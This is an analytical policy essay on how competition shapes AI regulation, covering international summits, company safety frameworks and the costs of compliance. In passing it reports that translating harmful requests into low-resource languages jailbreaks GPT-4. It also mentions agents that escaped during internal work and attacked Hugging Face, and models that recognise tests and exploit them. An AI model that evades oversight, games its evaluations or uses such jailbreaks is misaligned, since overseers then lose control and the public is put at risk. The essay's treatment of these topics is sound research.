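In the United States, part of the deregulation would probably have happened without competition from China. Trump's order of January 31, 2025, required agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and it covered many industries in which no Chinese competitor threatened American leadership. The early promise to repeal Biden's AI order and the attack on Colorado's AI discrimination law also suggest a general dislike of regulation and of rules that Republicans consider left-wing. Rivalry with China gave supporters of deregulation an argument that could also appeal to Democrats, but it had little effect in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on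 state AI laws.

Lobbying is a second explanation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Lobbying and competition are difficult to separate because lobbyists also warn about China, and a legislator's vote doesn't show whether they believed the warning or only wanted the donation. Garekar described Congress as so divided on AI that it seemed unlikely to pass laws before a major incident. A Congress that divided could have failed to act even without lobbyists or a Chinese rival.

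Expense and legal uncertainty best explain Colorado's postponement, and missing standards are enough to explain most of the EU's delay. Competition probably still affected how the EU responded. The EU could have kept the original dates and told regulators to be lenient until the standards were ready, but European leaders had spent a year worrying about economic decline and preferred a formal delay.

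Britain is the clearest case of competition leading a government to hold back on regulating AI. The government had promised a law, had a large majority in Parliament and did not have to wait for unfinished standards. But the evidence for its motives comes partly from unnamed officials, and the copyright dispute also caused delay. China's 2023 revisions are the next most plausible case, though Beijing's motives are harder to establish.

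None of these places has fewer AI rules than at the start of 2023, except perhaps the American federal government, which had almost none then. Competition seems to have affected how demanding the rules are and when they start more than whether governments regulate at all. The proposals that governments dropped or postponed were mostly the expensive ones: licensing, liability, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Disclosure and labeling requirements survived almost everywhere. Enforcement could still follow the pattern that Davies and Vadlamannati found for labor laws, but most AI laws are too new to tell.

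## How international summits have weighed innovation against safety

A government that is afraid to regulate AI alone can try to get its rivals to accept the same rules. Governments have had four opportunities to do so at a series of international summits: Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea's AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

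### What governments signed

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
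| Severe risks named | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | None | None |
| Innovation | Countries should consider "pro-innovation" rules | A goal alongside safety and inclusivity | A main priority | Policy should "enable innovation" |
| Company promises | Four developers agreed to testing before release | 16 companies agreed to set limits on risk | None in the statement | Share data on AI use; test in more languages |
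| Legally binding | No | No | No | No |

The first summit declaration was already a compromise between innovation and safety. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they also asked countries to consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" rules. They promised to study the risks together, but each country would write its own policies.

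Ministers in Seoul were more exact, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They described two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: giving real help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, and escaping human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also recognized their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models, the closest any of the summits came to acknowledging a duty to regulate. They planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without further safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

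The Paris signatories did not mention those thresholds. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they gave safety one short paragraph, praising the earlier summits and noting the companies' voluntary promises. The only risks they committed to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as false news. Their main priorities included access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment.

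Governments went further in the same direction in New Delhi. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". The signatories endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" and took note of optional guides and platforms. More governments joined after the summit, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organizations.

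The number of countries signing summit declarations roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the warnings of catastrophic harm disappeared. The Bletchley declaration is still the only one signed by both the United States and China that names catastrophic harm from AI. China sent officials and company representatives to Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but it appears on neither list of signatories there.

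The early declarations may matter legally even though they aren't binding. Under the European Court of Human Rights' test, a government can be at fault for a danger it knew or should have known about. A government that signed the Seoul statement would struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen a criminal using AI to build a biological weapon.

### Why the emphasis moved

Hosts strongly influence what a summit discusses, and the four hosts wanted different things. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister in 2023, hoped to make his country the home of global AI safety regulation. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India "widened the lens" to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. The Carnegie Endowment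 (2026) similarly described a shift in focus from existential risk at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's computing infrastructure for AI. Most of the 87 countries that backed India by signing the declaration have no frontier developer to regulate. Their governments have little say in how American and Chinese companies train models, but they can influence whether their own schools and hospitals get to use those models.

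The change of government in Washington also mattered. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. Vance had just told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British government, by contrast, complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security, so a refusal to sign is poor evidence that a government is indifferent to AI's dangers.

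A year later, the Trump administration signed the summit declaration in New Delhi. The declaration was not binding, so the United States could sign it without changing any of its policies. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, rejected centralized oversight of AI and urged countries to build their systems on American technology. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supplies intended to counter China.

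Investment gives hosts another reason to talk about opportunity. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The Indian conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and another, Adani, pledged $100 billion by 2035. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. A new data center benefits the host country directly, while a safety agreement helps every country about equally. A host competing for investment therefore has good reason to use a summit to court companies.

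Governments had already placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety on the agenda in Seoul, eight months before Trump took office, so his return cannot explain why the agenda first widened. Safety still had the longest and most detailed part of the ministers' statement in Seoul. Severe risks disappeared from the agenda only in Paris, where the host wanted investment and the American government was hostile to safety rules.

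### Whether wider benefits are also a duty

Defenders of the later summits argue that governments owe people the benefits of AI as well as protection from it. This duty has a legal basis in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognizes everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. The benefits can be greatest where experts are scarce. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which can be used in clinics that have no one trained to read them.

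*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to the report, Vaishnaw wrote that for India and other developing countries, safety was closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

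Wider participation can also make AI safer. Companies at the New Delhi summit promised to test their models in more languages and cultural settings, and a model's safeguards may fail in languages its developer has neglected. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got harmful answers to 79 percent of the requests, compared with less than 1 percent in English. The promised tests could help close such gaps if they cover safeguards in those languages as well as translation quality.

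Critics accept that access matters but object to what governments left out. Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, told Nolan that people in New Delhi had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, was glad that companies had promised anything at all and hoped that binding agreements would follow.

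The defenders are right that access deserved more attention than it got at Bletchley, but that doesn't explain why safety had to be dropped. A paragraph on biological weapons would not have reduced an Indian university's access to chips, and the ministers in Seoul had covered both subjects. Poorer countries also have an interest in safety rules, since an engineered virus would reach them too and their hospitals would be less able to cope. The duty to share benefits can justify a broader agenda, but dropping the warnings needs a different justification, such as competition or the need to get everyone to sign.

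### What became of the companies' promises

At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico found in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Later that year, the British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

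The Seoul promises were more ambitious. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to assess the dangers of its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it planned to stay below them. If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a framework covering these steps before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined by February 2025.

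METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed 12 companies with such frameworks in late 2025, including ten of the original 16. Bengio and colleagues also counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. That is a fairly good result for a voluntary scheme, but six of the original companies were still missing from METR's list well after the deadline.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it under pressure. In Seoul, the companies chose their own thresholds and said that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. They made no exception for competition. Yet OpenAI has since made some of its safeguards depend on what its rivals do, and Anthropic has dropped its promise not to train certain models without adequate safeguards. Both companies explained their changes publicly, as promised, but Anthropic's change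 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model if its risks cannot be kept within the company's thresholds.

No government could penalize either company for breaking a promise made in Seoul. The promises had more effect where lawmakers adopted the same idea. California's SB 53, for example, allows the state to fine a company that ignores its own framework. The summits may therefore have contributed to regulation by making these frameworks normal before any law required them.

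The New Delhi promises require much less restraint, and neither would require a company to delay a model. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, companies will share anonymous, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second promise covers testing in more languages. Four Indian developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, joined the international companies.

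### The scientific report that the summits commissioned

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit may be the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments there requested to give them a shared account of the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated people to an advisory panel, but the independent writers had the final say over the content. They made no policy recommendations. The panel lists China but not the United States, which had a representative on the panel for the first edition.

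The first edition, published in January 2025, warned that governments might invest less in managing risks if they saw a conflict between safety and international competition. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues observed that the pace of development can push developers to put speed before risk management and leaves public institutions less time to build expertise. Companies also have reasons to keep important information secret. Competition can therefore weaken regulation even if no minister decides to deregulate, because officials find it harder to understand the models they are supposed to control.

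Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its dangers takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but people may suffer serious harm while it waits for conclusive evidence.

Such evidence can age quickly. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covered research published before December 2025 and concluded that current systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control that nobody has a clear way to reverse. OpenAI regained control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack did not refute that conclusion. But a government that had waited for the report's third edition before preparing for such an escape would have prepared too late.

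The dilemma is much less serious for some rules than for others. An incident-reporting law produces the evidence that governments lack, and lawmakers can easily repeal it if it proves useless. A licensing system is harder to undo because an agency and an industry grow up around it. A government that is unsure about the danger therefore has good reason to hesitate over licensing but hardly any reason to delay reporting. The writers also found that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and exploit weaknesses in the tests. This makes reports of accidents outside the laboratory more useful to governments, and waiting for conclusive test results riskier.

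### The United Nations

The UN offers poorer countries more influence than a summit whose host chooses the agenda. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that support human rights on the internet. He wanted AI to be firmly based on human rights and warned about arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He also asked for companies, researchers and citizens' groups to have a real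 part in the process alongside governments, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

Rösti's list shows that a discussion of benefits and participation can still include serious harms. But he was speaking for a coalition of governments, and nobody at the meeting signed a treaty. The dangers he named come largely from how governments and others use AI, so they overlap little with the dangers that worried ministers in Seoul, such as weapons and models escaping human control.

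Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can impose binding obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. At a Council debate in September 2025, Kratsios rejected centralized international control of AI. Trump did the same in his General Assembly speech in September 2026. A binding Council resolution on frontier AI is therefore very unlikely while current American policy lasts.

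### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The United States and China have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call through this channel might persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack.

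The channel does not slow AI development or prevent the accident. Still, modest arrangements can come before stronger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. Both agreements came from leaders whom the crisis had recently frightened, though the hotline did not cause the treaty.

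Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Their governments gave different accounts of the result. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any. In the Chinese account, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

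These accounts are compatible but would require different things. "Human control" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone could switch the system off. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House recorded in its written account of the meeting. Nobody can yet hold either government to the 2026 agreement in the same way, because there is no common text to compare with its conduct.

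The talks are still evidence against the view that China would never discuss limits. They also weaken the excuse that the other side is unwilling, an excuse Goodin allows only to a government that would cooperate if its rival did. Once both presidents have publicly said they want guardrails or human control, each government has a reason to make the other an offer and find out whether it was sincere.

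### Plans for 2027

UK Prime Minister Burnham wants to turn such statements into common principles. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

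The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on AI regulation. It includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so it covers almost every frontier developer while remaining much smaller than the UN. But its declarations are not binding, and its members decide by consensus, so any of them could insist on weaker wording as a condition of signing.

The compact is only a proposal, and ministers in Seoul already supported much of what it contains, including outside evaluation of dangerous models and public accountability. It would add most if governments committed to specific actions with deadlines, such as telling one another about a serious incident within three days. A new statement that humans should stay in control would repeat what the US and Chinese governments have already said.

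The next summit in the original series will take place in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", so the word "safe" has returned. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the summit. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, promised in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors would have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

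ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) found that people consulted about the summit were frustrated by meetings that produce principles but no action. Some of the same people hoped the summit would bring Swiss inventions to investors' attention. Switzerland has the same temptation as France and India to use the summit to attract investment. The United Arab Emirates, which is investing heavily in AI, will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

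### Whether every major power chose innovation

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concluded in its review of AI governance in 2025 that every major power had chosen innovation over safety. Bharath Reddy, a Takshashila researcher, tries to explain in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) why this choice has been so hard to reverse.

Reddy begins with "creative insecurity", a term from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. When a country feels threatened from abroad, its rival political groups put aside their differences and pay for new technology. Reddy thinks this insecurity now feeds itself in two ways. First, a worried government supports its AI industry, which builds more capable models, and these worry other governments, which do the same. Second, worried governments refuse binding commitments, so international agreements stay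 too weak to reassure anyone and the worry continues.

Only one process pushes governments to regulate more. When AI causes visible harm, the public demands rules and governments eventually adopt them. Reddy calls this the "Lagging Brake" because harms take time to appear. Other processes make regulation harder. As investment grows, the industry lobbies more against rules, and as capable models become cheap and common, regulators have to watch thousands of companies instead of a few.

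The verdict describes the summits more accurately than it describes national laws. Governments did stop jointly naming severe risks at summits, but at home China, the European Union and several American states kept or added AI rules, mostly the less burdensome ones. Among the major powers, only the United States matches the verdict for 2025, and even there the federal government began voluntary testing of dangerous models in 2026.

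Reddy also makes the summits' decline look steadier than it was. He describes ever thinner commitments from Bletchley onward, and "the two most capable states walking away in Paris". But the Seoul commitments were stronger than Bletchley's, and China signed in Paris. The two countries that refused were the United States and Britain.

The two feedback processes are plausible, but a diagram of them can't show how strong they are. Suppose a new Chinese model raises American alarm by 10 points, and the American response leads China to do something that raises it by another 5. The next round adds 2.5, and so on, so the total approaches 20 points. If each round instead added more alarm than the last, the race would keep accelerating. Both cases produce the same diagram, but governments would need much stronger measures in the second. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

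Weak declarations could also have other causes. None of the summit texts was binding, so governments had no strong commitments for insecurity to weaken. A host that wants 87 signatures will tend to remove whatever a few countries dislike, even if none of them feels threatened.

Reddy thinks the pattern can change. He suggests better monitoring, so that governments can respond sooner, and points to sudden shocks that prompt action before harm slowly accumulates. His example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which led governments to consider checking models before release. He wrote on July 31, 2026, before that autumn's calls for pacing, the new American channel to Beijing and the British proposal. All of these followed frightening incidents with AI agents, as one would expect from his explanation. They also came while the race was as intense as ever, which suggests that insecurity can push governments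 toward an agreement as well as away from one. So far, however, the shock has changed leaders' statements and diplomatic contacts more than the commitments they have signed.

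## How much safety rules slow a country's AI industry

Vance and Cruz assume that most safety rules would slow American companies down. Even if they are right, the length of the delay matters, because losing five days to a rival is much less serious than losing five months.

### Two claims about rules and innovation

Critics argue that safety rules add expense and delay and may lead companies to leave. Abiri, who disagrees with the critics, cites a survey in which 43 percent of British technology founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. OpenAI told the British government that investment in AI infrastructure would go to places whose rules encourage AI development. Many founders who consider moving may never do so, however, and those surveyed were also worried about a shortage of capital.

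The opposite claim goes back to the economist Michael Porter. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that well-made environmental standards can trigger "innovation offsets". A factory that has to cut its waste may find a way to use less material, and the savings may cover part of the expense of complying, or even exceed it. *Regulate or Compete?* gives an example closer to AI. In 1974 Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraudulent credit card charges. The payment networks could no longer pass those losses on, so they developed neural networks to spot unusual purchases, one of the first commercial uses of the technology.

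In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) makes a more modest argument, which is easier to defend. She accepts that Europe trails the United States in technology but denies that strict digital rules explain the gap. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) summarizes her other explanations. National laws and languages still divide the European market. European companies depend on cautious banks, while American start-ups have venture capital. European bankruptcy law also punishes failure more harshly, and skilled foreigners have no single visa to work across the EU.

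The timing supports Bradford's argument, because Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets well before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. But she concedes that digital rules sometimes impede innovation, and the other causes she gives don't show how often they do. Her example of a helpful rule is also weaker than it looks. After the GDPR, Apple let iPhone users stop apps from tracking them. This helped Apple's own advertising business, but partly at the expense of rivals, which lost data that Apple could still use.

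### What followed Europe's privacy law

The GDPR let economists measure the effects of a strict technology law. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that would have attracted users.

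This study has no good comparison group. The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer lives, so hardly any apps were exempt. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Apple's store had no similar collapse, although the law applied there too. They pointed out that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store at the time. More than 116,000 apps were removed on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect.

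The GDPR still had some effect. Janßen and her colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the damage, but its results don't support blaming the law for the whole drop.

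Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman made a better comparison by counting venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones. The drop was 31 percent for ventures that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. The method assumes that the two markets would otherwise have followed the same trend. If a slowdown in Europe's economy had discouraged investors in the same months, the researchers could have mistaken it for an effect of the GDPR.

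A later study reduces the worry about a general European slump. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also compared industries that depend more on personal data with industries that depend on it less, on both sides of the Atlantic. A general slump would have hurt both groups, but in the more data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by a further 19.2 percent.

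These investment studies are the best evidence that a technology law can be expensive, but they are a poor guide to frontier AI. The GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which many of these ventures needed to make money, whereas a duty to report accidents doesn't restrict anything a developer sells. Legal expenses also burden a company raising its first million euros much more than one spending billions on data centers. And the data end less than a year after the law took effect. The effects were largest in the first six months, when nobody yet knew how regulators would enforce it. The results apply better to small companies that build products on other people's models, especially if those products handle personal data.

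### French companies with 49 employees

Some rules apply only to companies above a certain size, and companies may stay small to avoid them. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study how regulation affects new inventions.

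They found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. This could be a coincidence, so they also looked at how companies responded when demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Companies normally innovate more when their market grows, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because growth would have brought them under the extra rules.

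Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7 percent. That would lower annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent, a loss that compounds over decades. The researchers found a loss of incremental inventions but not of radical ones, since a company that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to try for something big enough to justify the expense.

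Leading AI developers have thousands of employees, so they passed such thresholds long ago. The study is more useful as a warning about how to write AI laws. Several apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a smaller developer might stop just short of that amount. Developers would have less reason to do this if a rule's demands grew gradually with a model's size or abilities.

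### What environmental rules did to competitiveness

Researchers have tested Porter's idea most thoroughly on pollution, and the results are less favorable than Abiri suggests. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018), a meta-analysis that pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications, found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect in either direction. Positive effects were more common for whole regions or countries than for single companies. Abiri cites this paper for his claim that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirmed that environmental rules consistently drive innovation.

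Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, pooled 58 papers and found that environmental rules had a positive effect on green innovation. That doesn't imply higher profits, since a rule against smoke can lead to better filters without making the factory more profitable. Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed the evidence and also found that environmental rules encourage clean technology, but the benefits don't appear large enough to cover companies' compliance costs. The rules can also reduce trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, though these losses are small compared with normal fluctuations in production.

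Porter's early critics made a blunter version of this point. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports their figures for 1992, when Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution and recovered less than $2 billion of it in savings. That comparison leaves out cleaner air, which was the purpose of the spending. A government can justify a safety rule if it protects people at a reasonable cost, even if the rule doesn't pay for itself in profits.

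Evidence from pollution rules is of little use for understanding a race in which weeks may matter. A steel mill can lose 1 percent of its output to a new filter and stay in business, but an AI developer that releases a model a month late may lose its customers to a rival. Direct evidence about AI is more useful here, even though there is much less of it.

### Estimates of what AI rules cost

The best-known figures concern the European Union's AI Act, and nearly all of them come from one study. In 2021, researchers at CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, and two consulting firms estimated for the European Commission that complying would cost 17 percent of AI investment, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. Mueller (2021) used the study in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* to predict that the law would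 cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that saw no urgent need to regulate AI.

The Commission called Mueller's estimate "flawed", Tech Monitor reported, and CEPS (2021) objected to how he used its numbers. The largest expense is a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and keeping records of a product. CEPS estimated that a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but only makers of high-risk AI that don't already have one would pay this. Mueller replied in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the disagreement is about how much AI the law would treat as high-risk.

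He was right about that. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to fall into the high-risk category. If high-risk projects make up 10 percent of investment, an extra 17 percent on those projects adds only 1.7 percent to the total, compared with 17 percent if every project were high-risk.

A low average cost doesn't help a small company that makes a high-risk product. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine that criticizes the law, estimates that a company with 50 workers would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterward. Even the lower costs that CEPS estimates could keep such a company from launching a product.

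These estimates barely apply to frontier models, because the 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest rules the European Parliament had proposed for such models would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had as much reason to find a low cost as Mueller had to find a high one.

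If the estimate of 1.34 percent was right, and a developer's progress is proportional to its spending, diverting that share of the budget would set the developer back by 0.0134 × 365, or about five days a year. Doubling the estimate would make it about ten days. Paperwork would therefore hardly affect a lead of several months, so the main question for frontier developers is how long a rule makes them wait.

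Reliable figures on the burden of California's SB 53 are scarce, but it is probably small too. The law's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If a company just above that threshold hired 20 people at $500,000 each to comply, it would spend $10 million, or 2 percent of its revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the same spending would be 0.1 percent. Several large developers had also published safety frameworks before California required them, so they had already done part of the work.

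### A few developers and thousands of users

A rule on frontier developers binds perhaps a dozen companies, while a rule on the use of AI in hiring or lending can bind many thousands. If ten developers each spent $20 million a year on compliance, the total would be $200 million, compared with $3 billion if 10,000 ordinary companies each spent $300,000. The larger expense might reduce the developers' sales, but it would barely delay the next frontier model because their researchers could keep working as before.

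These rules therefore affect different national goals. A government that fears a rival's military AI should worry most about delays at the frontier, while one that wants economic growth should worry more about delays for companies that use AI. *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (Martens, 2024) argues that Europe could raise its productivity by building applications on existing models, which takes far less computing power and money than building new ones. It asks the EU to shorten the period in which companies don't know what the AI Act requires of them.

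Europeans have also had to wait for some products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the United States and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for large platforms. These delays hurt European users, but the companies were responding to privacy and competition law rather than AI safety rules, and they kept improving the same products in California in the meantime. A developer loses some revenue and user feedback when a launch is delayed, but this is a much smaller setback than a delay in building the next model.

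### When a four-week test costs sixteen weeks

How long a safety test takes depends heavily on who runs it. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, some people testing its newer models had only days. In China, Abiri reports, a mandatory security review delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months in 2023. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once officials had standardized the paperwork. The early delay happened as much because the procedure was new as because testing was required.

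The timing of a test can matter more than its length. In an invented example, a country's developers lead a rival's by 26 weeks, and a new law requires four weeks of testing before each release. The rival has no such law, and both sides otherwise progress at the same speed.

If the developers work on their next model during the test, each model comes out four weeks later than it would have without the test, but the delays don't accumulate. The lead falls to 22 weeks and stays there however many models follow.

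If the developers can't begin the next model until the test is over, every release sets them back another four weeks. After four releases, the lead has shrunk by 16 weeks, to 10. The seventh test would put the rival two weeks ahead.

If a law requires testing before a company sells a model, the company's researchers can still use the model in the meantime. A law with almost the same wording could require testing before anyone inside the company uses the model, which may delay its successor, particularly now that AI does much of the work of building new AI.

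A law that requires testing only before public release causes less delay, but it also protects people less. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during internal work, so a test before public release would have come too late to stop them. A government could reduce this conflict by requiring a short test before internal use and a longer one before release. If the internal test took three days, testing four models would shorten the country's lead by 12 days, on top of the single four-week delay.

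The example may overstate the loss, because China already reviews many of its own models, so the difference between the two countries' delays may be less than four weeks. But the loss could be larger than in the example if the agency had a backlog. If the wait were 12 weeks instead of four, the developers who can't work ahead would lose almost their whole lead after two releases.

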